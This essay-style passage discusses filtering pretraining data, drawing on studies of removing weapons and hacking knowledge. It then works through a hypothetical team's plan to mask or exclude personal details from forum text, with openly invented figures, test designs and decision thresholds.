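Experiments on dangerous knowledge show that removing one subject from the training data need not do much harm to a model's other abilities, though this is indirect evidence about privacy filters. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) used a classifier at Anthropic to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose did not drop significantly.

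In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text without biological-weapons knowledge. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which removed 8.4% of pretraining documents. They report no damage to unrelated abilities. In an accompanying blog post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI reports that MMLU scores fell slightly with this filter, but that the best versions brought scores on the weapons test close to guessing.

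The blocklist wasn't very precise. In the last stage of training, it flagged 9.4% of documents, but a classifier cleared nearly half of them. Losing the harmless text hardly hurt the model, presumably because other pages covered the same subjects. But none of the general tests the researchers used (MMLU, PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage) would reveal a change in how a model handles a family quarrel.

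More recently, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. Moonshot removed the material from reinforcement learning as well as from the training corpus, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), so the drop from 90.5% to 81% doesn't measure the effect of a pretraining filter alone. The released model still does well on a general coding test, but the reports don't give the uncut version's score, so it is unknown whether the cuts hurt ordinary programming. The 81% score also suggests that general programming skill supplies much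 of what hacking requires.

Documents about weapons and cyberattacks use distinctive terms and tend to cluster in certain fields. A developer can list those terms, train a classifier on examples and test whether filtering has damaged the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. But personal writing isn't confined to particular terms or fields, because people describe their lives while discussing gardening, tax, software and grief. A filter for it would therefore remove a little text from every subject.

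It also has no telltale words. "Leeds" is harmless in an article about railways but helps to identify Dana when it appears next to "clinic" and "quit her job". A sentence may also contain both a private fact and a useful lesson. For example, "I think she's scared, because she keeps quoting Dickens at us" reveals something about Tomasz's mother and shows how a person infers fear from behaviour. A classifier can only keep or remove the whole sentence, so it can't remove the private fact and keep the lesson.

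The distinction may affect post-training too. Models trained with Rathi and Radford's token filter learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did, although experiments with toxic text had suggested that filtering would make refusal harder to learn. The result may not carry over to privacy, because medical questions are easy to recognise from their words, while whether someone may repeat a family secret depends on who told it to whom.

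### A worked example: one team and its forum corpus

Suppose a team has a corpus of one trillion tokens and 9% of it comes from forums, about the share in Wettig and colleagues' web corpus. That is 90 billion tokens, or 600 million posts averaging 150 tokens each. The team wants to stop the model from revealing private facts about named people, and to exclude all posts from patients or children.

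The following figures are invented, and a real team would replace them with results from its own audit. Contact details appear in 2% of posts and take up ten tokens in each. Names of private people appear in 25% of posts and take up six tokens in each. 26% of posts contain one or both, and these posts are 1.5 times as long as the average post. Health forums and forums for teenagers supply 10% of the forum text.

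| Filter | Tokens removed or masked | Share of forum text | Share of whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask contact details | 0.12 billion | 0.13% | 0.01% |
| Mask contact details and private names | 1.0 billion | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Exclude health and teenage forums, mask the rest | 9.9 billion | 11% | 1.0% |
| Drop every post with an identifier | 35 billion | 39% | 3.5% |
| Exclude all forums | 90 billion | 100% | 9% |

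Masking only contact details wouldn't prevent the harm, because Dana's name would remain. The third filter fits the team's aims and affects about a ninth as much text as excluding all forums. If half of the name detector's matches were wrong, as Presidio's were on C4, it would mask almost another billion tokens of ordinary words, so the team should fix the detector first.

The team then trains matched models on two corpora, one with the third filter and one without forums, with other web pages filling the gap. It runs these tests:

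- **Practical knowledge (main test):** questions whose answers the team could find only in forum threads.
- **Following an argument (main test):** consented discussions in which the model has to work out which point a reply answers.
- **Side effects:** MMLU, HellaSwag and Social IQa, calibration on the practical questions, and prediction of conversation transcripts in several dialects.
- **Identification:** readers with a search engine try to identify the people in 1,000 masked posts.
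- **Leaks:** before filtering, the team plants the details of 1,000 invented people in the forum text, then tries to extract them from the trained model.

Before training, the team writes down that it will switch to excluding all forums if readers can identify people in more than three of the 1,000 posts, or if the model outputs the details of more than five invented people. With three identifications in 1,000, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval would be just under 1%. The team may repair the filter once and repeat the test on new samples.

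The team will also exclude the forums if the results rule out a loss of more than two percentage points on each main test for the model trained without them. Otherwise, it will keep the masked forums if that model does significantly worse on at least one main test. If the result is unclear, the team will train more seeds. If it is still unclear, the team will leave the forums out, because a developer who relies on legitimate interest under the GDPR has to show that it needs the data.

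Each main test needs about 4,000 questions. If the two models differ on a fifth of them, the margin of error is 1.4 points, not counting variation between seeds. The questions must also be easy enough for models of that size to answer.

Suppose readers identify people in two posts, the model trained on the masked forums reveals nobody's details, and the model trained without forums scores 4.5 points lower on practical knowledge, with a margin of error of two points. The team keeps the masked forums. If the loss had been 0.3 points on both main tests, with a margin of 1.5, the team would have excluded them.

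### The risk that remains in the kept text

A filter that passes these tests still leaves many people exposed. After excluding the health and teenage forums, the team keeps 540 million posts. If readers could identify someone in 0.3% of them, that would be about 1.6 million posts, or 4.7 million at the upper end of the confidence interval. Detectors also miss contact details, which appear in about 10.8 million of the kept posts. A detector that finds 98% of these details would miss them in roughly 200,000 posts, and one that finds 63% would miss them in four million.

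A model is most likely to memorise details that appear many times, so the team should search for repeated strings after masking. Ramesh and colleagues cite several studies to support their view that simple anonymisation does not protect people enough.

Training filters also don't control what information a model gets later. EleutherAI explains that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use much of the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. If Tomasz's post is still online, an assistant with web search can find and repeat it, even if the developer excluded every forum from pretraining. Preventing that takes rules about what the assistant may look up and disclose.

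The unfiltered copy of the corpus is also a risk, since anyone who steals it gets the original names and addresses. The team should restrict access to it and delete it when it is no longer needed. The team should also record which threads it used for training, so that if someone objects, it can remove their posts before training the next model.
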